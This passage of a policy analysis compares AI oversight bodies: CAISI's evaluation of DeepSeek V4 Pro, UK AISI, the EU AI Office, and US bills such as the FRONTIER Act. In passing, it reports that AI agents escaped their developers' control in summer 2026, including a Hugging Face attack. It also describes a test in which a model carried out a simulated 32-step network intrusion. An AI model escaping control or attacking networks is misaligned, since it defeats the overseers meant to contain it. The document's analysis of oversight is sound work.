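The latest renaming followed President Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". By the end of September NIST had retitled its general web page on AI, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*. NIST now uses the term for the whole field, while most researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and many of them doubt that one exists yet. The change matters because the draft guide to attacks on AI systems is meant to give specialists a common language, and readers will have to translate its terms.

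Reuters reported that in October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). The Associated Press reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, although NIST's list of publications includes an August assessment of a Chinese model and the November draft on uplift.

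### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on May 1, 2026, shows what a standards body can contribute. V4 Pro is a Chinese model with open weights, which anyone can download and run, so CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission. It ran the model on rented cloud computers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

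NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* compares DeepSeek's model with two strong American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and a cheaper one, GPT-5.4 mini, on nine benchmarks in five fields. The figures are percentages of tasks solved, except in the last row.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
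| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Olympiad and research-level science (FrontierScience) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| Three mathematics contests (range) | 96–100 | 92–95 | 90–93 | 96–97 |
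| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

DeepSeek's own report put V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI placed it about eight months behind, close to OpenAI's GPT-5. The estimates differ mostly because of the choice of tests. V4 Pro nearly matched or beat Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics, where the questions have been public for some time. It did much worse on PortBench and the abstract puzzles, which CAISI and the puzzles' designers had kept private. A model can do well on a public test partly because similar questions, or the answers themselves, were in its training data. CAISI had also fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick them to make DeepSeek look bad.

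For the overall score, CAISI adapted a statistical method that examiners use to compare students. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's probability of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of success. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6, which is 199 points ahead, should succeed about 75 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead and should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

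The method has limits. It gives each model a single ability score, although V4 Pro is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, and a different weighting would change the eight-month figure. The margin of error, 28 points either way for V4 Pro, doesn't account for the choice of weights. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only a subset of the challenges. On the longer tasks, it capped how much text a model could process, which makes the comparison fair but may understate what a patient attacker could get from the model.

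Outsiders can't fully check the private tests, though CAISI has promised to describe PortBench. A larger limit is that the evaluation measured V4 Pro's capabilities but didn't test whether the model would help with a biological weapon, deceive its users or ignore its safeguards. Some of CAISI's other work comes closer to those questions. In July it joined UK AISI to test whether Kimi K3, another Chinese model, could turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

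CAISI's role in promoting American innovation might bias it against Chinese models, and its 2025 report gives some reason to suspect this. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* counted low adoption as one of the ways DeepSeek lagged behind, although market share has little to do with safety. It also found DeepSeek behind on cost. In 2026, however, CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks it could compare. CAISI listed this result among its key findings, even though the administration can't have welcomed it.

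### What NIST offers and what it lacks

CAISI's work on DeepSeek is good evidence of its skill. The Federation of American Scientists says its evaluations have been consistently rigorous and have earned it credibility with both companies and officials. NIST also has a political advantage no other American host can match. Two administrations with nearly opposite views on AI regulation have kept CAISI, and Republicans and Democrats on the House Science Committee voted unanimously in June to put it into law.

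NIST's reputation for neutrality is strong, but it has been damaged before. In 2006 NIST published a method for generating random numbers that the NSA had helped write and pushed it to adopt. Cryptographers soon pointed out that whoever designed the method could have built in a secret way to break encryption that relied on it, and in 2013 leaked documents suggested that the NSA had done so. NIST told people to stop using it. This matters for AI because CAISI also needs help from security agencies that know things they can't publish. The encryption contest succeeded because outsiders could attack every design, which is much harder to arrange for a classified test.

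The most obvious weakness is money. CAISI's budget is small, and its parent, NIST, is short of funds too. The Biden administration asked for about $1.5 billion for NIST in 2025, and Langevin reports that Congress provided $1.157 billion, with more than a quarter reserved for projects legislators had picked. She also cites a 2023 National Academies report, which found that 63 percent of NIST's research facilities fell below the Commerce Department's standard for acceptable buildings, some with leaking roofs and black mould.

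The condition of the buildings matters because AI companies will not hand valuable weights to a tester that can't protect them. CAISI could rent cloud computers to test V4 Pro because anyone could already download it. Some tests of a closed model also require its weights, such as looking for a backdoor or studying what happens inside the model as it answers. Without a secure place to run the model, CAISI has to work through the developer's servers and trust the developer to supply the right version and not to keep the questions. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways to run such tests without either side revealing its secrets. Such software could help, but it can't replace a secure building.

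CAISI also cannot compel companies to cooperate. A standards body can have powers of compulsion, though people often assume otherwise, and NIST already has one. After the World Trade Center collapsed, Congress let it investigate building failures and subpoena documents and witnesses. NIST still can't order anyone to change a building. It makes recommendations, mostly to the private organisations that write model building codes.

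Congress could give CAISI a similar power to demand access to models and leave penalties for unsafe models to another body. But the precedent suggests that investigations could be slow. NIST published its final report on 7 World Trade Center, the third tower to fall, in 2008, seven years after the collapse.

### Would testing politicise NIST?

Keegan McBride, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, thinks the danger is to NIST itself. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST’s Integrity* (2024), he argues that the agency has succeeded for over a century by keeping politics out of measurement. If it judges particular AI systems, companies and campaigners will have strong reasons to influence the verdict, and people will come to doubt its other work. He thinks NIST should develop methods for testing AI but be wary when legislators ask it to do the testing. He accepts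 that NIST is probably a good home for the institute.

McBride's main example is the appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as the institute's head of AI safety in 2024. NIST staff reportedly threatened to resign because they thought his links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about human extinction from AI, would damage the agency's objectivity. The story came from anonymous sources, but it suggests that a dispute about which AI risks to take seriously can become a dispute about NIST.

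One reply to McBride's point about incentives is that NIST has judged commercial products for decades. It has tested face recognition software since 2000 and publishes the results under the companies' names. In 2019 it examined 189 algorithms and found that many wrongly matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Developers kept submitting their software even though this finding was politically very sensitive. But a poor score in that programme might cost a company some sales, while a poor result from CAISI could now contribute to an order that takes a model off the market. This makes McBride's point stronger than when he made it.

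Langevin thinks underfunding is the bigger threat, because Congress keeps giving NIST new AI duties without enough money to carry them out. She proposes an independent foundation that could raise private funds for NIST. The foundation attached to the National Institutes of Health has raised $1.2 billion since it began. Private money would help NIST recruit, but the most likely large donors are AI companies, and using their money to pay the people who test their models would create the doubt that McBride wants to avoid.

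Events since 2024 have proved McBride partly right. Politicians have changed CAISI's name, directors and vocabulary, but nobody has publicly shown that they changed a test result. The interference so far has come from politicians rather than from companies lobbying over particular scores, so limiting NIST to writing test methods and leaving the testing to others would not have prevented it. Moving CAISI to another part of the Commerce Department would shield NIST's work on clocks and reference materials from the controversy, but the same Secretary would still appoint CAISI's head.

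### Plans to strengthen CAISI

Two legislative proposals and one from a think tank would give CAISI more money and a firmer legal position. A bill that "authorizes" spending only permits it, and Congress must provide the money separately each year.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, makes the fewest changes. It would keep the center inside NIST, authorise $20 million a year and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name and a return to the acronym CAISI. Testing would remain voluntary for companies and could be classified. The center's director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and would decide whether to publish an evaluation. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would allow, but not require, the Commerce Secretary to study whether the center should leave NIST. The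 arrangement would expire after five years.

The bill also forbids any government, federal or local, to use information a company gives the center "to regulate an activity" related to it. A promise like this encourages candour, as NASA's does among pilots. But it is unclear whether the ban covers what CAISI discovers by testing a model that a company has lent it. If it does, the Commerce Department could not restrict a model on the basis of a serious danger that CAISI found in it. Congress should settle this before it asks any regulator to rely on CAISI's tests. It could, for example, protect the company's documents and what its engineers say, but not the test results.

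The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks $20 million is too little for the duties the bill assigns. In committee, he offered amendments to raise the figure to $100 million and remove a limit of 15 specially paid technical experts. Roll Call reports that he withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers, and that the committee's chairman also favours a higher budget. The bill has not become law.

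Obernolte was also working with Representative Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a much broader draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2026. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it charge fees and pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* places CAISI in the Commerce Department but does not name NIST as its home. In return for these powers, the draft would for three years override state laws aimed specifically at AI development.

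This draft would change CAISI's work considerably. CAISI would license the private evaluators that large developers must hire, receive their audits and take reports of serious incidents, which would be due within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger. Federal and state attorneys general would pursue the penalties. NIST already does somewhat similar work, accrediting laboratories that test products ranging from building materials to voting machines. But that accreditation is usually voluntary, whereas these licences would support a legal duty on developers. Companies might also become less open with CAISI because prosecutors could obtain its files.

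Congress could avoid much of this by letting CAISI set the technical criteria for evaluators while another office issues the licences. In July Trahan co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which keeps licensed evaluators but makes a new under secretary responsible for them and leaves CAISI out.

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 plan from the Federation of American Scientists, is the most ambitious of the three. Its "CAISI+" would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, and would have 80 to 150 technical staff. Unlike the two congressional proposals, it deals directly with secure computing, giving the center a computer that is cut off from outside networks and able to resist the best state hackers. The Federation cites an estimate that this computer would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips. Most of the difficulty is in the security, which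 AI developers themselves haven't achieved. Construction would begin only after the first year, and until then CAISI would borrow classified computers from the Energy Department's laboratories.

The Federation hoped to have all this working by early 2027. CAISI's appropriation is the same $10 million a year as when the Federation made the proposal, so the plan has hardly begun. Congress could start smaller by paying for the secure computer first, perhaps at an existing laboratory, because CAISI will need one wherever it ends up.

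The plan's emergency role fits a standards body less well. The director of CAISI+ would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks, contribute to the daily intelligence briefing and be able to call urgent meetings of the National Security Council's senior committees. A president facing a dangerous model would want advice within hours, but NIST's authority comes from publishing its methods and giving people time to criticise them. A director who regularly briefs the president in secret would find it hard to work that openly as well. CAISI could supply the test results and leave the advising to an official who already works for the president.

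## Placing the work inside the executive: the United Kingdom and the European Union

In Britain the people who test AI models also advise the head of government, sometimes in public. UK AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models. They also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs on November 30 (transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026), and his office published the whole letter that day.

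UK AISI has the prime minister's attention but no legal power over any company. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand a model's weights and fine the developer. Neither body is independent of the executive that created it, so comparing them helps show what legal power adds. The comparison is imperfect because UK AISI started earlier and has more technical staff.

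### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced UK AISI's forerunner, a taskforce with £100 million to spend. The government modelled it on the taskforce that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines, which worked around the usual departmental procedures. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair, reporting directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. That November Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park, where several leading developers agreed that governments should test their models before release. Parliament did not legislate for the taskforce, the institute or the testing.

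The institute formally belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its website still lists it there. But Burnham's government now has a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade and a Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, so it is unclear which ministry UK AISI will end up in. A body not established by statute has to move whenever a prime minister reorganises the departments. UK AISI has so far outlasted two prime ministers and a change of governing party, and the only obvious harm was a new name and a narrower focus on security in February 2025.

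It has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its most senior researchers earn up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service but low for an AI company. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) nonetheless credits it with bringing top technical people into government.

### Access without legal power

At first the voluntary approach went badly. Politico reported in April 2024, five months after the summit, that Google DeepMind was the only major developer to have given the institute any early access. By the end of that year, UK AISI and its American counterpart were jointly testing unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The developers had publicly promised a prime minister access, but the promise had fairly little effect until the institute had testers whose findings the developers' engineers wanted.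 Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute's pre-release tests have since identified dozens of vulnerabilities.

In April 2026 UK AISI published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability led Anthropic to restrict its release. In one test, the model had to carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

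The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the test doesn't show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-guarded company. Three successes in only ten attempts are also consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The result is still useful to a government because it shows that a model can sometimes carry out a long attack alone, which short puzzles can't show.

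The European Commission waited longer for the same model. According to The Next Web, it asked for months before Anthropic agreed in June to share Mythos. This is probably the best evidence that skill and good relations can matter more than legal form, although the Commission's powers had not yet taken effect. Anthropic may also have agreed partly because a refusal could become expensive in August.

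UK AISI depends on the goodwill of both AI companies and the US government for access to models, and that goodwill has limits. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that its access to models before release has been under threat. The American order against Anthropic in June 2026 covered all foreign nationals, a group that includes most British government testers. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". A British law requiring access would not solve this problem, because if the US government forbade access, an American company would have to disobey one government or the other.

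### The law that Parliament hasn't passed

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's planned laws, Keir Starmer's Labour government, newly elected, promised to seek suitable legislation for developers of the most powerful models, BusinessCloud reported. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers, but no bill followed.

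The government's tone then changed. In July 2025 an MP asked whether UK AISI would get statutory powers. The minister, Clark (2025), began her written answer, *AI Security Institute*, by calling AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Lloyd (2025) gave a similar answer that October, also headed *AI Security Institute*. As Jones (2026) pointed out in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, the King's Speech of May 2026 again left out an AI bill.

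The agent escapes of summer 2026 revived the idea. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of statutory powers to access models or stop a dangerous system. So far the government is only considering whether the regime around a cybersecurity bill already under discussion could cover serious AI incidents and near misses, though the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has promised to "legislate wherever necessary". As of early December 2026, UK AISI still had no statute.

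There is a reasonable case for leaving the institute dependent on voluntary cooperation, since new powers could make developers less candid. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. But Parliament could grant it access to models and incident records and leave any penalties to another body, as Congress could for CAISI. The institute could then get access even if a company stopped cooperating, which it cannot do today.

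### How the EU AI Office is built

The European Commission proposes EU laws, enforces many of them and negotiates trade deals for the whole bloc. It created the AI Office in early 2024 inside its department for digital policy. According to the annotated text in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, the AI Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission, and any reference to one means the other. Under *Article 88, EU AI Act*, only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and it entrusts this to the Office. So the Office's officials investigate, but the Commission, led by politicians whom the member states nominate, takes the formal decision.

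One advantage of this arrangement is that each developer deals with a single body. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, contrasts this with European privacy law, which is enforced by authorities in 27 countries, some of them understaffed and inconsistent.

The Office is short of staff too. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, it employs more than 140 people, but only a little over 40 work in its AI safety unit. Most of them have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also helps, and Anthropic offered it access to Mythos.

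A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office. Members serve renewable two-year terms, and the European Commission allows no more than three from any one country. The panel can send the Office a formal alert about a risk, which may lead to an evaluation, and its members can carry out evaluations themselves. On October 9, 2026, the panel held a special meeting on models that had escaped their developers' control. One member, Hjalmar Wijk, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation.

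Wijk's presence points to a difficulty in appointing evaluators. The Commission must first consider any contract a candidate has had with an AI developer in at least the previous year. The rule is sensible, but many of the best testers learned their trade by working with AI companies.

The Commission also has its own research service, the Joint Research Centre, which has advised the Office on how to define and classify general-purpose models. Its algorithm centre in Seville already studies the systems of large online platforms to help enforce another EU law. The American nuclear regulator uses national laboratories in a similar way, but the Office and the Joint Research Centre are both part of the Commission.

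### From a request for information to a fine

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. These powers become more severe at each stage, though the Commission doesn't have to use all of them.

The Commission usually starts by requesting information, such as technical documentation or reports on how a developer tested a model. By early September it had sent requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, according to MLex (2026). It can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading reply, even if the company's models are safe.

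If the answers aren't enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, the Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92* of the Act after consulting a board of the member states' representatives. The Commission's request for access must give its reasons and a deadline. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how far that access can go. The Commission may ask for the model's source code and weights, the computers it runs on and every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer can't record the test questions, whereas CAISI has to rely on a developer's promise.

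Under Article 93, after evaluating a model or finding that its developer has broken the rules, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The developer may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make those binding and close the matter.

Lawyers disagree about how strong this power is. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, told MLex that the Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are its strongest power. That seems too pessimistic. Article 93 only lets the Commission make a request, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. The July regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken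 the law. A company might argue in court that the Commission can't give itself such a power in a regulation about procedure. Scannell also said that a ban may achieve little if people can still get the model online, and that objection is harder to answer.

The last stage is a fine, which *Article 101* caps at 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3 percent at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years from the offence to impose a fine, though its own investigative steps restart that period. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

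These procedures are much clearer than the American arrangements of summer 2026, but slower. Under the EU rules, only the interim measures would produce a decision within days.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents before it could compel them to answer, Foo reported on July 31 in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), relying on reporting by Euronews, says the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the Office's first requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

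By early December, a spokesperson would say only that officials were assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to the Commission's inquiries. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. Formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has not announced an evaluation, restriction or fine for either company.

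The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models that a company hasn't yet put on the market or into service. The Hugging Face attack began in a test that involved unreleased models, so on a plain reading OpenAI has a good argument that the Act doesn't cover what happened.

The Commission could reply in two ways. First, it could point out that the exemption explicitly excludes testing in real-world conditions, and these agents ended up on real websites, although nobody planned to test them there. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act can't create "a regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. Second, the Commission could argue that using a model inside the company may itself count as putting it on the market. It told MLex that this was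 possible and that it would judge each incident separately.

That second reading would matter well beyond these two cases, because the Act would then cover models that a company never intends to release. It also stretches the ordinary meaning of "market" quite far. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the law, thinks the Commission's case-by-case approach leaves companies too uncertain, and he wants a clear interpretation soon. He thinks legislators should change the law if the exemption turns out to cover escaped agents.

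The dispute shows one drawback of legal power, since a regulator can act only on what its legislators anticipated. EU legislators wrote the AI Act expecting the danger to arrive when a model went on sale. UK AISI has no statute to limit it, so it can examine an internal model as soon as a developer agrees.

The inquiries provide less evidence on whether companies will keep giving voluntary access once enforcement begins. Companies gave the Commission some documents voluntarily, but not enough to satisfy it, and they may have been cautious because a request backed by penalties was weeks away. UK AISI was still receiving the newest models in October, after enforcement had begun in Brussels, so developers didn't respond by shutting out government testers completely. But UK AISI doesn't pass its findings to a British regulator that could punish developers. A country that put its testers and enforcers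 in the same institution would run a greater risk of losing voluntary access, and nobody has tried that arrangement for long enough to learn much from it.

### Policing companies that a government wants to attract

Both governments also want AI companies to invest, which gives them some reason not to embarrass those companies. On the day it renamed the institute, the British government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. An agreement with OpenAI followed that July, covering possible investment in data centres and closer sharing of technical information with UK AISI.

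This hasn't obviously softened UK AISI's work. The directors' letter was bad publicity for the industry, and the prime minister read it aloud. But UK AISI can't block a product, so ministers can publish its warnings and still welcome the investment. If it could halt a release, ministers might have to choose between acting on an unwelcome finding and keeping the investment.

The Commission already faces that choice. Fortune (2026) describes AI enforcement as part of a "tech sovereignty" strategy that combines regulation with record investment in AI infrastructure. The AI Office is inviting European AI companies to offer their products through a network of innovation centres. Its lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, will support work on both adopting and testing AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency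 requirements* (2026). By Carrigan's test this is a warning sign, because a serious finding against a model could hinder the Office's own efforts to spread AI.

The Office could be biased against American companies or in their favor. Most of the frontier developers it supervises are American, while the companies it promotes are European, so it might be tempted to treat the Americans harshly. A good check will be whether it questions Mistral, the leading French developer, as closely as it questions OpenAI. Trade pressure encourages leniency toward the Americans. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, The Next Web reports. The Commission also conducts the EU's trade talks, so it would have to deal with the trade consequences of any AI fine it imposed.

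Court review protects a company from an unfair fine but does much less for the public if the Commission quietly decides not to act. A business that builds on a model and complains about its developer can comment before the Commission closes a case it has opened, but ordinary citizens have no such right.

Other governments have kept their testers further from ministers. Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, which can hire on academic terms. Canada's institute is in the industry department, but CIFAR, an independent research organisation, runs part of its research programme, so university scientists can choose questions that officials might not. Japan put its institute in a technology agency overseen by the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which once housed the country's failed nuclear regulator. The institute only advises, so the old conflict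 between promoting an industry and regulating it matters less for now, but it would return if Japan gave the institute power over companies the ministry promotes.

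## Creating a new regulator

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give the Energy Department power over dangerous models. Other American proposals would give that power to a new official or institution. They range from an office inside the Commerce Department to a cabinet department, and they differ a good deal in what the new body could order and who could overrule it.

### The Commerce office proposed in 2024

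In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for dealing with extreme risks from AI, meaning its use to help carry out biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. They suggested four possible overseers for AI developers: a committee drawn from several agencies, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency. In December they and Senator Maggie Hassan introduced a bill that gave the job to Commerce.

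The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, introduced by Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues, would have created an AI Safety Review Office led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary whom the president would nominate. The bill used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to satisfy the office that a model had adequate safeguards before releasing it. The bill lapsed about two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended and Romney retired.

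### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill of 2026, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), is less strict because it would let a developer release a model without asking the government first. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of them, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September. He also wanted to add language on containing models after the Hugging Face attack.

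The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in this table. The amounts cover the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
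| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire a yearly auditor; register; report every three months on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed evaluator for continuous assessment |

Breaking these rules could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day, although failing to register costs only $10,000 a day.

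A company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to move up a tier. A laboratory that spent billions on a model, used it only for its own research and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier. The under secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them. This protects small companies from a regulator that wants to expand its authority, but it is a drawback because each year's models can do more with the same computing power.

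The bill covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must have helped with a weapon in a way that public sources couldn't, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

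It is reasonable to accept a developer's precautions if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but there is no agreed way to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of thousands of deaths. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that the developer would make this judgement itself before a release. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the group's president, Brad Carson, points out that the developer has a strong incentive to go ahead.

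### The licensed evaluators

The evaluator is supposed to correct for that incentive. To get a licence, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. A licensed evaluator would have access to the developer's unredacted records, systems and staff. At least every six months it would send a report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the findings first, the way the AEC's reactor division softened the Idaho laboratory's reports.

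The developer would still choose the evaluator and pay it. The bill's main safeguard is that the under secretary must revoke an evaluator's licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. But the bill shields evaluators from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where a victim can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations would take the work without some protection, but this much leaves evaluators with little to fear except losing their licence. If there were only two or three evaluators, the under secretary might hesitate to revoke one's licence.

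The need for private evaluators is disputed. In the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (June 2026), the sponsors defended them as more agile than a federal regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the government could assess frontier laboratories itself, perhaps faster and with more independence, because there are only about five. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that the government do the checking first and hand it over gradually if a healthy private market develops.

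ARI's sequence looks right for the first few years. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have up to a year from the first licence to hire an evaluator. A developer might therefore not have an evaluator until about 18 months after the bill became law. The ban on state rules about catastrophic AI risk would begin at once and have no end date. The Office of Representative Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws that the ban is aimed at.

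The sponsors narrowed that ban between June and July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan reports that this change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft. LawAI, a legal research group, had called that draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it without narrower limits on the states and somewhat stronger federal powers. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, praised the new version's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

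*Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the June draft protected whistleblowers across the whole industry and that the July bill has no such protection. An employee could still report an incident through the under secretary's confidential channel, which is open to the public, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing them for it.

### One dangerous model, day by day

The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers are the most carefully drafted part of the bill. Suppose an evaluator finds that a very large developer is internally using a model that could disable hospital networks on its own, and that the model's safeguards don't work. The table assumes the Secretary serves an order on day 5 and the developer takes as long as it can to contest it.

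| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| 3 | Last day for the evaluator to refer the case to the Secretary (72 hours) |
| 5 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which binds the developer at once |
| 8 | Last day for the Secretary to send the order to Congress |
| 15 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 45 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
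| 48 | The Secretary issues a final order, and the developer can sue |
| 50 | Day on which the provisional order would have lapsed without a final one |
| 138 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding |

Before serving the provisional order, the Secretary must give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order can be narrow, for example by letting staff keep using the model on computers with no network connection. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Disobeying the order could cost $10 million a day, and someone who wilfully breaks it could go to prison for up to ten years.

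At the hearing, the developer can see everything the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary has to show "adequate evidence" for the order. But the Secretary picks the hearing officer. The final order needs a written finding with reasons, and the Secretary must publish it with secrets redacted.

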